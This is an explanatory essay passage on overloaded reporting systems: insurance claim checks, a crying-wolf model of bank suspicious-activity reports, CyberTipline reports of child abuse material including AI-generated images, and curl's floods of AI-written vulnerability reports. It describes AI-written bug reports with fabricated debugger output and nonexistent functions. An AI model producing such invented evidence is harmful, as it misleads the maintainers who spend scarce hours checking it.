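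The insurer may not mind the delay much. If investigators reject all 900 fabricated claims, it avoids paying out £1.8 million, while the 7,740 hours of checking would cost only about £310,000 at £40 an hour. The delay mainly hurts customers, some of whom need the money to repair a car or a roof.

Investigators can also reject genuine evidence. In September 2026 Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the British firm Woodgate & Clark, was worried that people were dismissing real footage as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). How often this happens is unknown, and it may not show up in an insurer's own figures, because a wrongly rejected claim looks like detected fraud.

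Debevoise warns insurers against measures that delay or wrongly deny legitimate claims. The possible checks it lists include detection software, original image files, photographs from several angles with an object for scale, and a live video call in which an employee tells the claimant where to point the camera. The call seems the most useful of these for an honest customer with a flagged photograph, because it can settle within minutes whether the damage exists. It doesn't help if the customer has already had the damage repaired.

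When a customer has exaggerated a real loss but the proof is uncertain, insurers often pay the undisputed part and refuse the rest, according to Debevoise. Paying the undisputed part early could also help honest customers in a backlog, who would get some of their money while they wait.

### The crying-wolf model

Insurers can choose how many claims to query, but the law requires banks to report suspected money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as legitimate income, to a government agency called a financial intelligence unit. A bank can be fined if the authorities discover a case it failed to report, but it loses little beyond the time spent on the report if the customer turns out to be innocent. Banks therefore have an incentive to over-report, and laws on reporting child abuse material give online platforms a similar one.

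*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents the first formal model of this problem. Banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and the authorities use the reports to choose whom to investigate. Fines give banks a reason to report, but excessive fines make them also report transactions that are less suspicious. The authorities then learn less from each report, and can learn less overall even though they receive more reports.

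A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. For each transaction, the bank estimates the probability p that it is money laundering. A report costs the bank an amount c in staff time. If the bank stays silent about a laundering transaction, the authorities discover it with probability q and impose a fine F. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

p × q × F > c

or, put differently, whenever p is greater than c ÷ (q × F). A higher fine lowers this threshold.

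Suppose that a report costs $50 and that the authorities discover one unreported case in ten. The bank handles 10,000 transactions of three kinds:

- 100 look highly suspicious, and 30% of them are laundering (30 cases).
- 900 look slightly odd, and 3% of them are laundering (27 cases).
- 9,000 look ordinary, and 0.1% of them are laundering (9 cases).

The authorities can investigate 100 transactions. They cannot tell from the reports which transactions worried the bank most, so they choose among the reported ones at random. If they receive no reports, they choose from all 10,000 transactions.

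| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if p is above | Reports | Laundering cases reported | Cases the authorities find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| $5,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $50,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 66 | 0.7 |

Raising the fine from $1,000 to $5,000 helps a lot, because the bank starts to report its most suspicious transactions. Each further increase makes the bank report more laundering, but the authorities find less of it. At $1 million the bank reports every transaction, so the authorities know no more than if it had reported none.

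A fee for each report would have the opposite effect. With a fine of $50,000, a fee of $450 would raise the cost of a report to $500 and return the threshold to 10%, and the authorities would again find 30 cases.

Cheap text generation works like a negative fee on reports. If drafting software cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the bank's reporting threshold falls from 10% to 1% when the fine is $5,000. The bank then sends 1,000 reports instead of 100, and the authorities find about six cases instead of 30, even though nobody has changed the fine or sent a decoy. The same software could help the authorities if it were good enough at picking out the most suspicious reports.

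The collapse in the last two rows depends on the assumption that all reports look alike to the authorities. If the bank stated honestly in each report how strongly it suspected laundering, the authorities could start with the most suspicious cases and still find 30 cases of laundering. Real reports describe what the bank saw, which must help. But a bank has a reason not to call a transaction harmless in writing, since the authorities may later discover that it was laundering.

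Takáts found real-world evidence consistent with the model, but a later Italian study found evidence partly against it. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks reported more, especially when the authorities then intervened in some way, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

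This result is good evidence against the belief that more pressure on banks only adds useless reports. It is consistent with the model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point. Italian banks may not have passed that point, like the bank in the example when its fine rises to $5,000.

### Millions of reports, and who uses them

FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, about 13,000 a day. That was about 12% more than the 4.3 million it received in 2022. Banks and other businesses also sent 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which the law requires whether or not anything looks suspicious. The ten organisations that sent the most suspicious activity reports accounted for about 45% of the 2024 total (FinCEN, 2025).

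FinCEN imposed only three fines in fiscal year 2025, but they totaled more than $1.3 billion. A bank that compares fines this large with the cost of one more report will probably file the report.

Reading all 4.8 million of these reports at five minutes each would take 400,000 hours, or about 250 people working 1,600 hours a year. Investigating them would take far longer, since one money-laundering investigation can take months.

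FinCEN doesn't publish the share of reports that somebody opens or acts on, so the evidence about their use is indirect. Government agencies searched its data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. All but 2.5 million of these searches came from federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems. The number of searches doesn't show how many reports were used, because some reports can turn up in many searches and others in none.

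FinCEN already held at least one report linked to the main subject in 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the IRS, the American tax authority, opened in fiscal year 2025. But only 11.7% of their investigations started from a report. Investigators apparently use the reports much more often to learn about someone they already suspect than to find new suspects.

This weakens the crying-wolf argument for investigators who look up a name, because they see only the reports about that person and aren't hindered by several million others. The extra reports may even help, since a transaction that looked trivial to the bank can matter to someone who knows the rest of the story. In 37 successful prosecutions nominated for a FinCEN award, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports of various kinds, an average of 437 per case. The model applies better when the authorities use reports as alarms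 and have to choose a new suspect from millions of candidates.

The 88.6% figure should also be treated with some caution, because a report about a suspect may not have helped the investigation. The main subject had a cash report in 66.8% of the cases that the IRS investigators opened, but anyone who regularly handles large amounts of cash will have some of these reports.

FBI figures show roughly how few suspicious activity reports concern people under active investigation. FinCEN lists five FBI programmes, including those for complex financial crime and international terrorism. Their subjects appeared in at most 20,132 reports in fiscal year 2025, about 0.4% of the total. The share that is ever useful must be higher, because other agencies also use the data and some of the remaining reports will become useful years later.

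In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users of the data, 91% considered it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86% said that it had been used to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of these results. People who find the data useful were probably more likely to answer.

### Fewer reports, or better ones

*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) explains that the United States and Europe both moved from a rule-based to a risk-based approach to reduce over-reporting. Banks were supposed to concentrate on the cases they considered risky instead of applying the same rules to every case. American reports have kept rising since, though the number of transactions may have grown too.

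In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform that would judge a bank's programme by how well it combats illicit finance rather than by technical compliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had for too long asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork" (Compliance Alliance, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*). In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*).

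Three other banking regulators made matching proposals at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under its version, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and pay less attention to isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the agency issues the final version.

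In the model, this lowers the fine a bank can expect for missing a single case, so the bank should report fewer doubtful transactions. The effect depends on whether banks believe that supervisors will tolerate an occasional miss. A compliance officer who remembers the $1.3 billion in fines may keep reporting everything until supervisors have tolerated such misses for several years.

Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* objects that the proposal uses "outcomes" loosely. A bank can control the quality of its monitoring and reports, but not whether the police use a report or prosecutors pursue the case. If the term leaves a bank unsure how supervisors will judge it, the bank also has a reason to keep sending reports.

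FinCEN also wants to encourage banks to use AI for monitoring, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. A bank can send fewer and better reports if AI helps it distinguish laundering from ordinary business, but the authorities will get more reports if the bank uses AI mainly to write them faster.

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the reform does not go far enough. In a comment to the regulators, he argued that the Treasury should at least raise the thresholds for all such reports substantially, using inflation as the benchmark. Higher thresholds would reduce the number of reports even if banks stayed as cautious, because they would no longer have to report smaller transactions.

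A higher threshold would also remove some information that investigators look up. Cash reports directly started only about 1% of the IRS investigations, which suggests that they are poor at alerting investigators to new cases. But two-thirds of the investigations concerned someone with a cash report on file, and some of those people would have no report under a higher threshold.

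## Reports to the CyberTipline: separating real children from synthetic images

American internet companies have a reporting duty much like that of banks. Federal law requires them to report suspected child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it and, since 2024, online enticement and child sex trafficking as well. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a mostly publicly funded non-profit, has run since 1998. Police use the reports to find children in danger.

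Researchers warned in 2024 that AI-generated images would soon flood the CyberTipline. In 2025, reports linked to generative AI rose more than twentyfold, but most of the increase did not involve AI-generated images.

### From a company to a detective

Companies find much of the material by hash matching. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and companies compare the hashes of their users' files with those of images that analysts have already confirmed as illegal. When two hashes match, the company's software often files a report without anyone looking at the image.

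NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is, sometimes tries to locate the child, and makes the report available to the police. Reports about users in the United States go mainly to 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces. A task force can investigate a report itself, pass it to local police or close it.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. All but about 170,000 came from companies, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of them. About 77% of the reports concerned users outside the United States.

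NCMEC first labels each report a "referral" if it gives the police enough information to act, or "informational" if it does not or if it concerns an image that many people have already reported. In 2025, it also escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

### What makes a report usable

A detective needs to know who uploaded the file and when. The most useful clue is usually the IP address, which identifies an internet connection. The detective also needs the file itself, or the text of the chat, and whatever the company knows about the child. But companies must state only the type of incident and its time. In 2025, more than 10% of company reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offence took place.

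The form also has checkboxes, including one that states that a company employee has viewed the file. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that police need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company has viewed. Other courts have allowed police to open such a file without a warrant if it had a hash match, so the rule varies by jurisdiction.

NCMEC cannot open such files either, because a 2016 ruling treated it as a government entity, bound by the constitutional limits on searches. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains that the ruling also makes NCMEC reluctant to tell companies what to look for or report. If it did, a court might regard the company as an agent of the government and exclude the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitates to give companies written advice on what a good report contains, even though it is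 well placed to do so.

### Reports that look alike

For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people at companies, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations. They found that police had too many reports and could not tell which ones to pursue first. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one image, with nothing in either to show that one will lead nowhere and the other to someone who is abusing a child. One officer said that many big cases had each started from a single file with the lowest priority rating.

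A later article, *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024), draws on the interviews to describe an imagined morning when a detective finds eight new reports. Two concern old images of people who are now adults and have already had help. The detective spends half an hour on another before discovering that it concerns a user already reported to a local force weeks earlier under a slightly different name. Three contain the same illegal meme, which people share as a joke, and closing them takes 15 minutes. The detective gets a warrant for the seventh and finds the meme again. The last is a chat in which someone is extorting money from a child, who needs help at once.

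The memes resemble the alerts that security analysts call true but trivial. Sharing one is a crime, so the company is right to report it, but no child needs help. Companies can tick a box to flag a meme, which lets NCMEC mark the report as informational, but they often leave it blank.

The study's local figures come from individual officers. One task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or 48 minutes per report in a working year of 1,600 hours. An officer in a local department had 240 a year and considered all of them actionable. In a city of 100,000 people, an officer received between 18 and 50 a year and kept about 12 investigations open while also working on homicides and other crimes. One task force officer described having to leave some reports for another day, knowing that "there is a kid in there".

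Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States ranged from 5% to 7.6%. Nobody knows how many of the other reports would have led to an abuser if the police had investigated them fully.

AI cannot have caused this backlog, because most of the interviews took place in 2023, when only 4,700 of 36.2 million reports had any link to generative AI.

The load on American police has probably grown since then. The task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023, and NCMEC traced 1.9 million to individual states in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because other agencies can also see the 1.9 million. Part of the growth probably comes from the REPORT Act of 2024, which extended mandatory reporting. Companies sent 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

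### The forecast of a flood

Grossman and colleagues expected AI to make all this much worse "over the next several years". They based the forecast on a recent day when NCMEC received a million reports because of one viral meme, and managed only because software could group the copies together. A million different AI-generated images would match neither one another nor anything on the hash lists, and the researchers thought that NCMEC could not handle them with its existing technology.

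Some readers mistook the forecast for a description of the present. NCJA's *Tip Line Overwhelmed by AI Generated Child Abuse Material*, a summary for people who work in criminal justice, reported that a surge of AI-generated material was already overwhelming the authorities.

Later figures seemed to confirm the forecast. AI-linked reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* points out that part of the first increase came from changes in reporting, since more AI companies had begun to send reports and were including attempts as well as finished images. Most of the second increase came from one company.

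### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Journalists repeated the story, and it also appeared in the press release for a Senate bill.

Bloomberg found in January 2026 that Amazon's reports came from checking the data it was collecting to train its AI models, much of it from the public web, against a database of known abuse material. Each match produced a report. A spokesperson said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, which carried the Bloomberg investigation.

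Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports in the supposed flood involved no AI-generated images. The misunderstanding had lasted six months, partly because the form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it for a newly generated image, a user's written request, an old photograph that someone uploaded to an AI tool, or a match in training data. These reports all look the same unless the company adds an explanation.

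Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse material. The company had deliberately set its matching to be over-inclusive and acknowledged that this "yields a high percentage of false positives", but it did not publish the percentage. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of these false positives only the week before, and that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash.

By the end of the year Amazon's AI division had sent 1.1 million such reports. This incidental flood may have taken up little police time, because the reports came from one sender, in one form, with nothing to investigate, and NCMEC could set them aside together. They did more obvious damage to public understanding. For months, legislators and journalists believed that AI-generated material was far more common in the reports than it was. Any real lead in them was also lost, because Amazon said it had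 no details about where the files came from.

### What the other reports contained

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the remaining AI-linked reports into categories. The figures are minimums.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, no usable information | 1,100,000 |
| Users processing or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
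| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the categories add up to about 330,000, while subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000. Rounding could explain the gap. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cites the research institute Childlight for the higher number and notes that this number counts tips, not victims or images.

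Even 400,000 is less than 2% of all the reports NCMEC received in 2025. The 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-generated material make up about 0.03%. The total rises to 182,000, or 0.9%, with the two categories in which users tried to make such material or altered existing files. Many of these reports began when someone uploaded an abuse file to an AI tool, and such a file may well show a real child.

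NCMEC staff also count individual files, and they classed 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies sent more than 167 million files in just two of those years, 2023 and 2025, so the AI-generated share is below 0.1%. The 158,000 files are also far fewer than the million different images that Grossman and colleagues had in mind.

The flood of synthetic images had therefore not arrived by the end of 2025. But the count of files includes only those that staff recognised as synthetic. It would leave out images realistic enough to pass for photographs, which are the most likely to send the police looking for a child who does not exist.

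### Why new images are harder to sort

NCMEC can handle millions of files because so many are copies. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images and only 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Once an analyst has labelled a file, software recognises later copies. This leaves staff more time for files without a match, which may show an unidentified child who is in danger now.

A newly generated image also matches no known hash, so it ends up among the files that most need attention. Establishing whether there is a real child to find may take a lot of work. Hash matching filters out much of the other noise, but it doesn't help with a new image until someone has examined it once.

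The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds such material and works to have it removed. In IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its chief executive writes that analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know the scene never happened. They would not have this clue with an unfamiliar child.

The report describes a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem in which investigators spend time separating synthetic images from photographs, delaying help for children in immediate danger. This is plausible, but the IWF did not measure it. The passage relies on another charity's web page and a 2023 study, and it gives no figures for hours spent or cases delayed.

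Synthetic images were still a small share of the IWF's reports in 2025. It confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Only 491 reports, about 0.16%, contained realistic AI-generated material, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. One report can cover many files, and the IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in all. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that this was 14% more than in 2024.

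Videos account for all of that growth. They rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Still images increased again in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 in the first six months, against 4,512 in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the 2025 rate, but not quite twice the 2024 rate. Such counts depend on where analysts look, and a single large collection can change them.

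### Why companies do not label AI images

Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff had identified 158,000. (Amazon's reports are presumably missing from this count because they came without files.) The box was unreliable, since most of the reports that carried it in the first half of 2025 did not involve AI-generated images, and most of the AI-generated images that NCMEC found had no label.

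In 2025 Stanford researchers interviewed 52 people, including company staff, police officers and teachers. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms report what they find without systematically trying to determine whether it is synthetic, so NCMEC and the police have to work that out. Staff who review content for the platforms believed that AI-generated material was still uncommon on them.

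Pfefferkorn's Techdirt article *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) explains why companies hold back from checking whether an image is AI-generated. They have to report the file either way, so the extra check has no benefit for them. It also makes moderators spend longer looking at images that can harm them psychologically. And a company may fear that if it mislabels a photograph of a real child as AI-generated, a police officer will put the case aside.

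### The cost of each mistake

If investigators mistake a real child for a synthetic one, the abuse may continue. For a single file, that is far worse than the opposite mistake, which wastes working hours. But in a unit with a backlog, those hours come from other cases, and if one of them involves a child in danger, that child's abuse may continue too.

The better policy therefore depends on how common synthetic images are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit receives 50 files a month, each showing a different unidentified child, and has time to investigate only 50. Synthetic files then begin to arrive too. The unit can choose files to investigate at random, or it can use a detector and close every file labelled synthetic. The detector recognises 90% of synthetic files but also wrongly labels 4% of real ones.

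| Synthetic files a month | Real children's files investigated, no detector | Real children's files investigated, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 48 |
| 10 | 42 | 48 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |

When one synthetic file arrives, the detector does slightly more harm than good, because it makes the unit close two real cases to avoid one pointless search. With 50 synthetic files, it lets the unit investigate 20 more real cases, although the unit still closes two by mistake. The unit could reduce the harm by moving files labelled synthetic to the end of the queue instead of closing them, but with 50 synthetic files it would never reach the end.

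NCMEC and the IWF report that generated images make up a low share of files, so investigators should usually assume that an unfamiliar child is real. The share among new, unmatched files matters more for this decision, and it is probably higher because generated images are concentrated there. Nobody seems to have published that share, or measured how often investigators mistake real children for synthetic ones or synthetic ones for real.

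Doubt about images can also help offenders in court. A defendant may claim that a genuine recording is AI-generated and shows no identifiable child. The IWF considers such arguments limited so far, but expects the risk to be greatest in countries where the law treats synthetic material differently.

### Real children behind synthetic images

Many synthetic images depict real children, so child protection organisations object to treating them as a distraction, as this comparison has so far. Someone may alter a photograph of a classmate, or train an image generator on pictures of a survivor whose abuse ended years ago. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-generated material, and in many cases the offender knew the child and had direct access to them. A detective who dismissed such an image because the scene never took place could miss a child in danger.

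Children also report such images themselves. In the first half of 2026, young people in Britain sent 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have involved AI.

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that images depicting no real child may still make it easier for people to start offending and may desensitise them to more extreme material. They reject the suggestion that synthetic images could be a safe substitute. The evidence for an effect on behaviour is less direct than the evidence of harm to the children depicted. The IWF cites a 2021 Finnish survey in which 37% of respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material.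 The survey predates today's image generators, and it cannot show that viewing the material caused the contact.

The objection is right that synthetic images are not mere noise, because a report about one can be a true positive for an officer investigating who makes or shares abuse material. In 2025, police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects connected with a group that distributed entirely AI-generated material, and arrested 25 people. But an officer deciding which child to look for first still needs to know whether the image shows something that happened, and to whom. One platform employee told the Stanford researchers that it was extremely difficult to tell an entirely synthetic child from the likeness of a real one, even with significant effort.

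### Better reports and their limits

The simplest remedy is a better reporting form, and Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single AI box with separate options for generated images, attempts to generate them and matches found in training data. NCMEC replied that it had begun to modernise its reporting system, which would take several years, but that companies would still decide how much information to provide. Some have started to provide more, and in early 2026 NCMEC saw significant improvements in reports from Amazon's AI division, the dating app Grindr and the AI company xAI.

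The STOP CSAM Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025, would make the label compulsory. Companies would have to indicate whether software had created or altered a file, if that information was reasonably available, and could face a penalty of $50,000 to $250,000 for knowingly leaving it out. Pfefferkorn objects that the wording would cover a real photograph that someone had merely brightened, so the label would no longer help the police sort reports. Companies that fear a fine might also apply the label whenever they are unsure, much as banks report doubtful transactions.

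OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes common reporting standards and a consistent way to classify suspected synthetic content. This would make labels from different companies comparable, though not necessarily correct. Software can help with the classification. A few people the Stanford researchers interviewed thought it recognised AI-generated abuse material about as well as other abuse material, while others found that results varied from tool to tool. A small platform that sends only a few reports a year may have no such software.

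Another approach is to look at the sender rather than the image. Grossman and colleagues suggest that NCMEC check whether an uploader's IP address is already known for sharing abuse material on other networks, and link reports that seem to involve the same person. This could help a detective choose between two similar reports without deciding whether either image is synthetic. But it does little to expose an offender who has left no other trace. NCMEC has also struggled to keep the engineers it needs because technology companies pay more.

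Congress has dealt with one cause of lost cases. Companies once had to keep reported material for only 90 days, so it was often gone by the time a detective asked for it. The REPORT Act extended the period to a year, as Pfefferkorn (2024) notes in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. Reports now stay useful for longer, but a child may still need help while a report waits to be investigated.

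Hiring more detectives would shorten the wait only if they had more staff to support them. One task force officer told Grossman and colleagues that even ten detectives would need a team to carry out search warrants, interview people and examine devices. The officer also said that identifying the victims from a single tip could take six months.

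## Vulnerability reports to the curl project: from false reports to too many true ones

Even before AI-generated images made up a noticeable share of CyberTipline reports, police had more reports than they could investigate. The maintainers of curl, a free software project, can trace their overload to AI much more directly. In 2025 people sent them many AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. In 2026 the false reports largely disappeared, but so many accurate ones replaced them that the maintainers had more work than before.

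curl transfers data over the internet. Most people who depend on it have never heard of it, because other programs use its code library, libcurl, to upload and download files. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish developer who leads the project, puts the number of installations at roughly 30 billion on his blog, in everything from phones and cars to medical devices. A serious flaw could therefore affect almost anyone with a connected device. The security team had seven members in 2025, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, and some of them have only a few hours a week for curl.

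### What a false report costs

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. curl started one in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. The bounty was $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg wrote that curl had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time the programme ended.

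Most reports were wrong even before AI became a problem. Six years in, Stenberg counted 520 reports, of which 78 (15%) described real vulnerabilities. Another 104 described ordinary bugs, which an attacker could not use to harm anyone. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", the usual name for worthless AI-generated material.

Each report starts out private. A team member usually replies within an hour, and several members then try to reproduce the problem and question the reporter. If the flaw is real, they rate its severity, write a fix, work out which versions it affects and publish an advisory. They also assign it a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

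Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimates that each report takes three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports arrived in one week in July 2025, which by that estimate took between 12 and 96 hours. A volunteer who has three hours a week for curl could spend all of them on one false report.

A reporter can ask a language model to find a flaw and make it sound alarming, then send the result without checking it. If this takes five minutes and the team needs 3.5 hours to reject each report, an hour of the reporter's time takes up 42 hours of the team's.

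*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report that claimed a new way of attacking curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The debugger output was fake, and the function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist. A search of the code would have revealed this at once, but a reader would have to suspect a fabrication before thinking to search. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

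He later learned to recognise such reports by their politeness, perfect English and many bullet points, but a report of a real flaw can have the same style.

### From one in six to one in twenty

In a February 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had dropped from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, Brockmeier reports. Obvious AI slop explains only part of the drop. It made up about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025. If the rest had been as good as before, the share of real vulnerabilities would have fallen from 15% to 12%, but it fell to 5%. Stenberg had also noticed more bad reports that he could not clearly attribute to AI, though he often suspected it.

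The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, where curl's developers already worked. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the payments.

By April, reports were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. Nearly all reporters now used AI, but slop was no longer a problem.

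The volume kept rising. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, wrote that 18 reports arrived within 24 hours on one Thursday in May, as many as the project used to get in two months. *The pressure* (2026), another of his posts, describes a 50-hour work week as normal for him even before the flood. During the flood, he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and the rest of the project had to wait.

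### Why better reports can mean more work

The following comparison uses 100 reports at the 2025 confirmation rate and 200 at about the spring 2026 rate. It assumes that the team spends 3.5 hours assessing each report, which is within the range Stenberg gave, and ten more hours on each confirmed vulnerability for the fix, the search for affected versions and the advisory. The ten-hour figure is invented.

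| | 100 reports, 5% confirmed | 200 reports, 15% confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 | 30 |
| Reports that are not vulnerabilities | 95 | 170 |
| Hours assessing reports | 350 | 700 |
| Hours on confirmed vulnerabilities | 50 | 300 |
| Total hours | 400 | 1,000 |
| Hours per confirmed vulnerability | 80 | 33 |

Precision triples, and the team spends less than half as much time on each vulnerability it confirms. But its total workload rises to 2.5 times the earlier level, and the number of reports that are not vulnerabilities also rises, from 95 to 170.

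If the team still had only 400 hours, it could assess 80 of the 200 reports and deal with about 12 vulnerabilities. That is more than twice as many as before, so curl would become safer faster. But unlike in the first case, when the team got through every report, another 18 real vulnerabilities would be left in the queue, and anyone with similar AI tools might find them too.

The comparison probably understates the extra work. Stenberg notes in the talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that better reports take longer to assess. A detailed argument about real code takes more thought to check than an invented function. If each report took five hours instead of 3.5, the second total would be 1,300 hours. Ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of reports in 2026 (86 of 200), also need fixing.

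Duplicates also add to the load, because many people run the same tools on the same code. The team can reject a duplicate quickly once it recognises one, but two AI-written reports of the same flaw may not look alike.

### Forty-five claims from one scanner

In late October 2026 curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service the AI company Anthropic uses to search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. An automated email announced the first 45 results on 5 November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the curl team's verdicts on them.

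| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong finding had the matter backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The quality of this batch depends on what counts as a real incident. Only 11% of the claims were vulnerabilities, a smaller share than in the average report of 2026. But 41 of the 45 claims (91%) identified something that needed fixing, compared with probably less than 60% for reports earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that the findings were of high quality but that bugs were labelled as vulnerabilities far too readily.

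The maintainers had also begun to apply a stricter definition of a vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have qualified a year earlier. A stricter definition can lower precision even if the reports are as good as ever.

An earlier review had a similar result. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week reviewing curl's code. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the review produced 22 issues, and the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

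Anthropic's own figures look far better because they measure something else. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that outside security firms had examined 6,376 of its models' findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as valid. A finding counts as valid even if the maintainers decide not to fix it, for example because nobody could normally reach the faulty code. The firms also prioritise more serious findings, whereas curl's batch contained one medium-severity claim and 44 low-severity ones.

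The dashboard also shows how far fixing lags behind finding. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew that 629 of the vulnerabilities had been fixed. In May it had reported 1,596 and knew of fixes for 97, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Fixes for some of these were surely in progress, since a fix always comes after the report.

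### Minor flaws make work for other people too

The maintainers can't ignore low-severity flaws. Under the rules of the CVE system, a reporter can appeal if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, and somebody else will assign one. Every number also creates work for the organisations that use curl.

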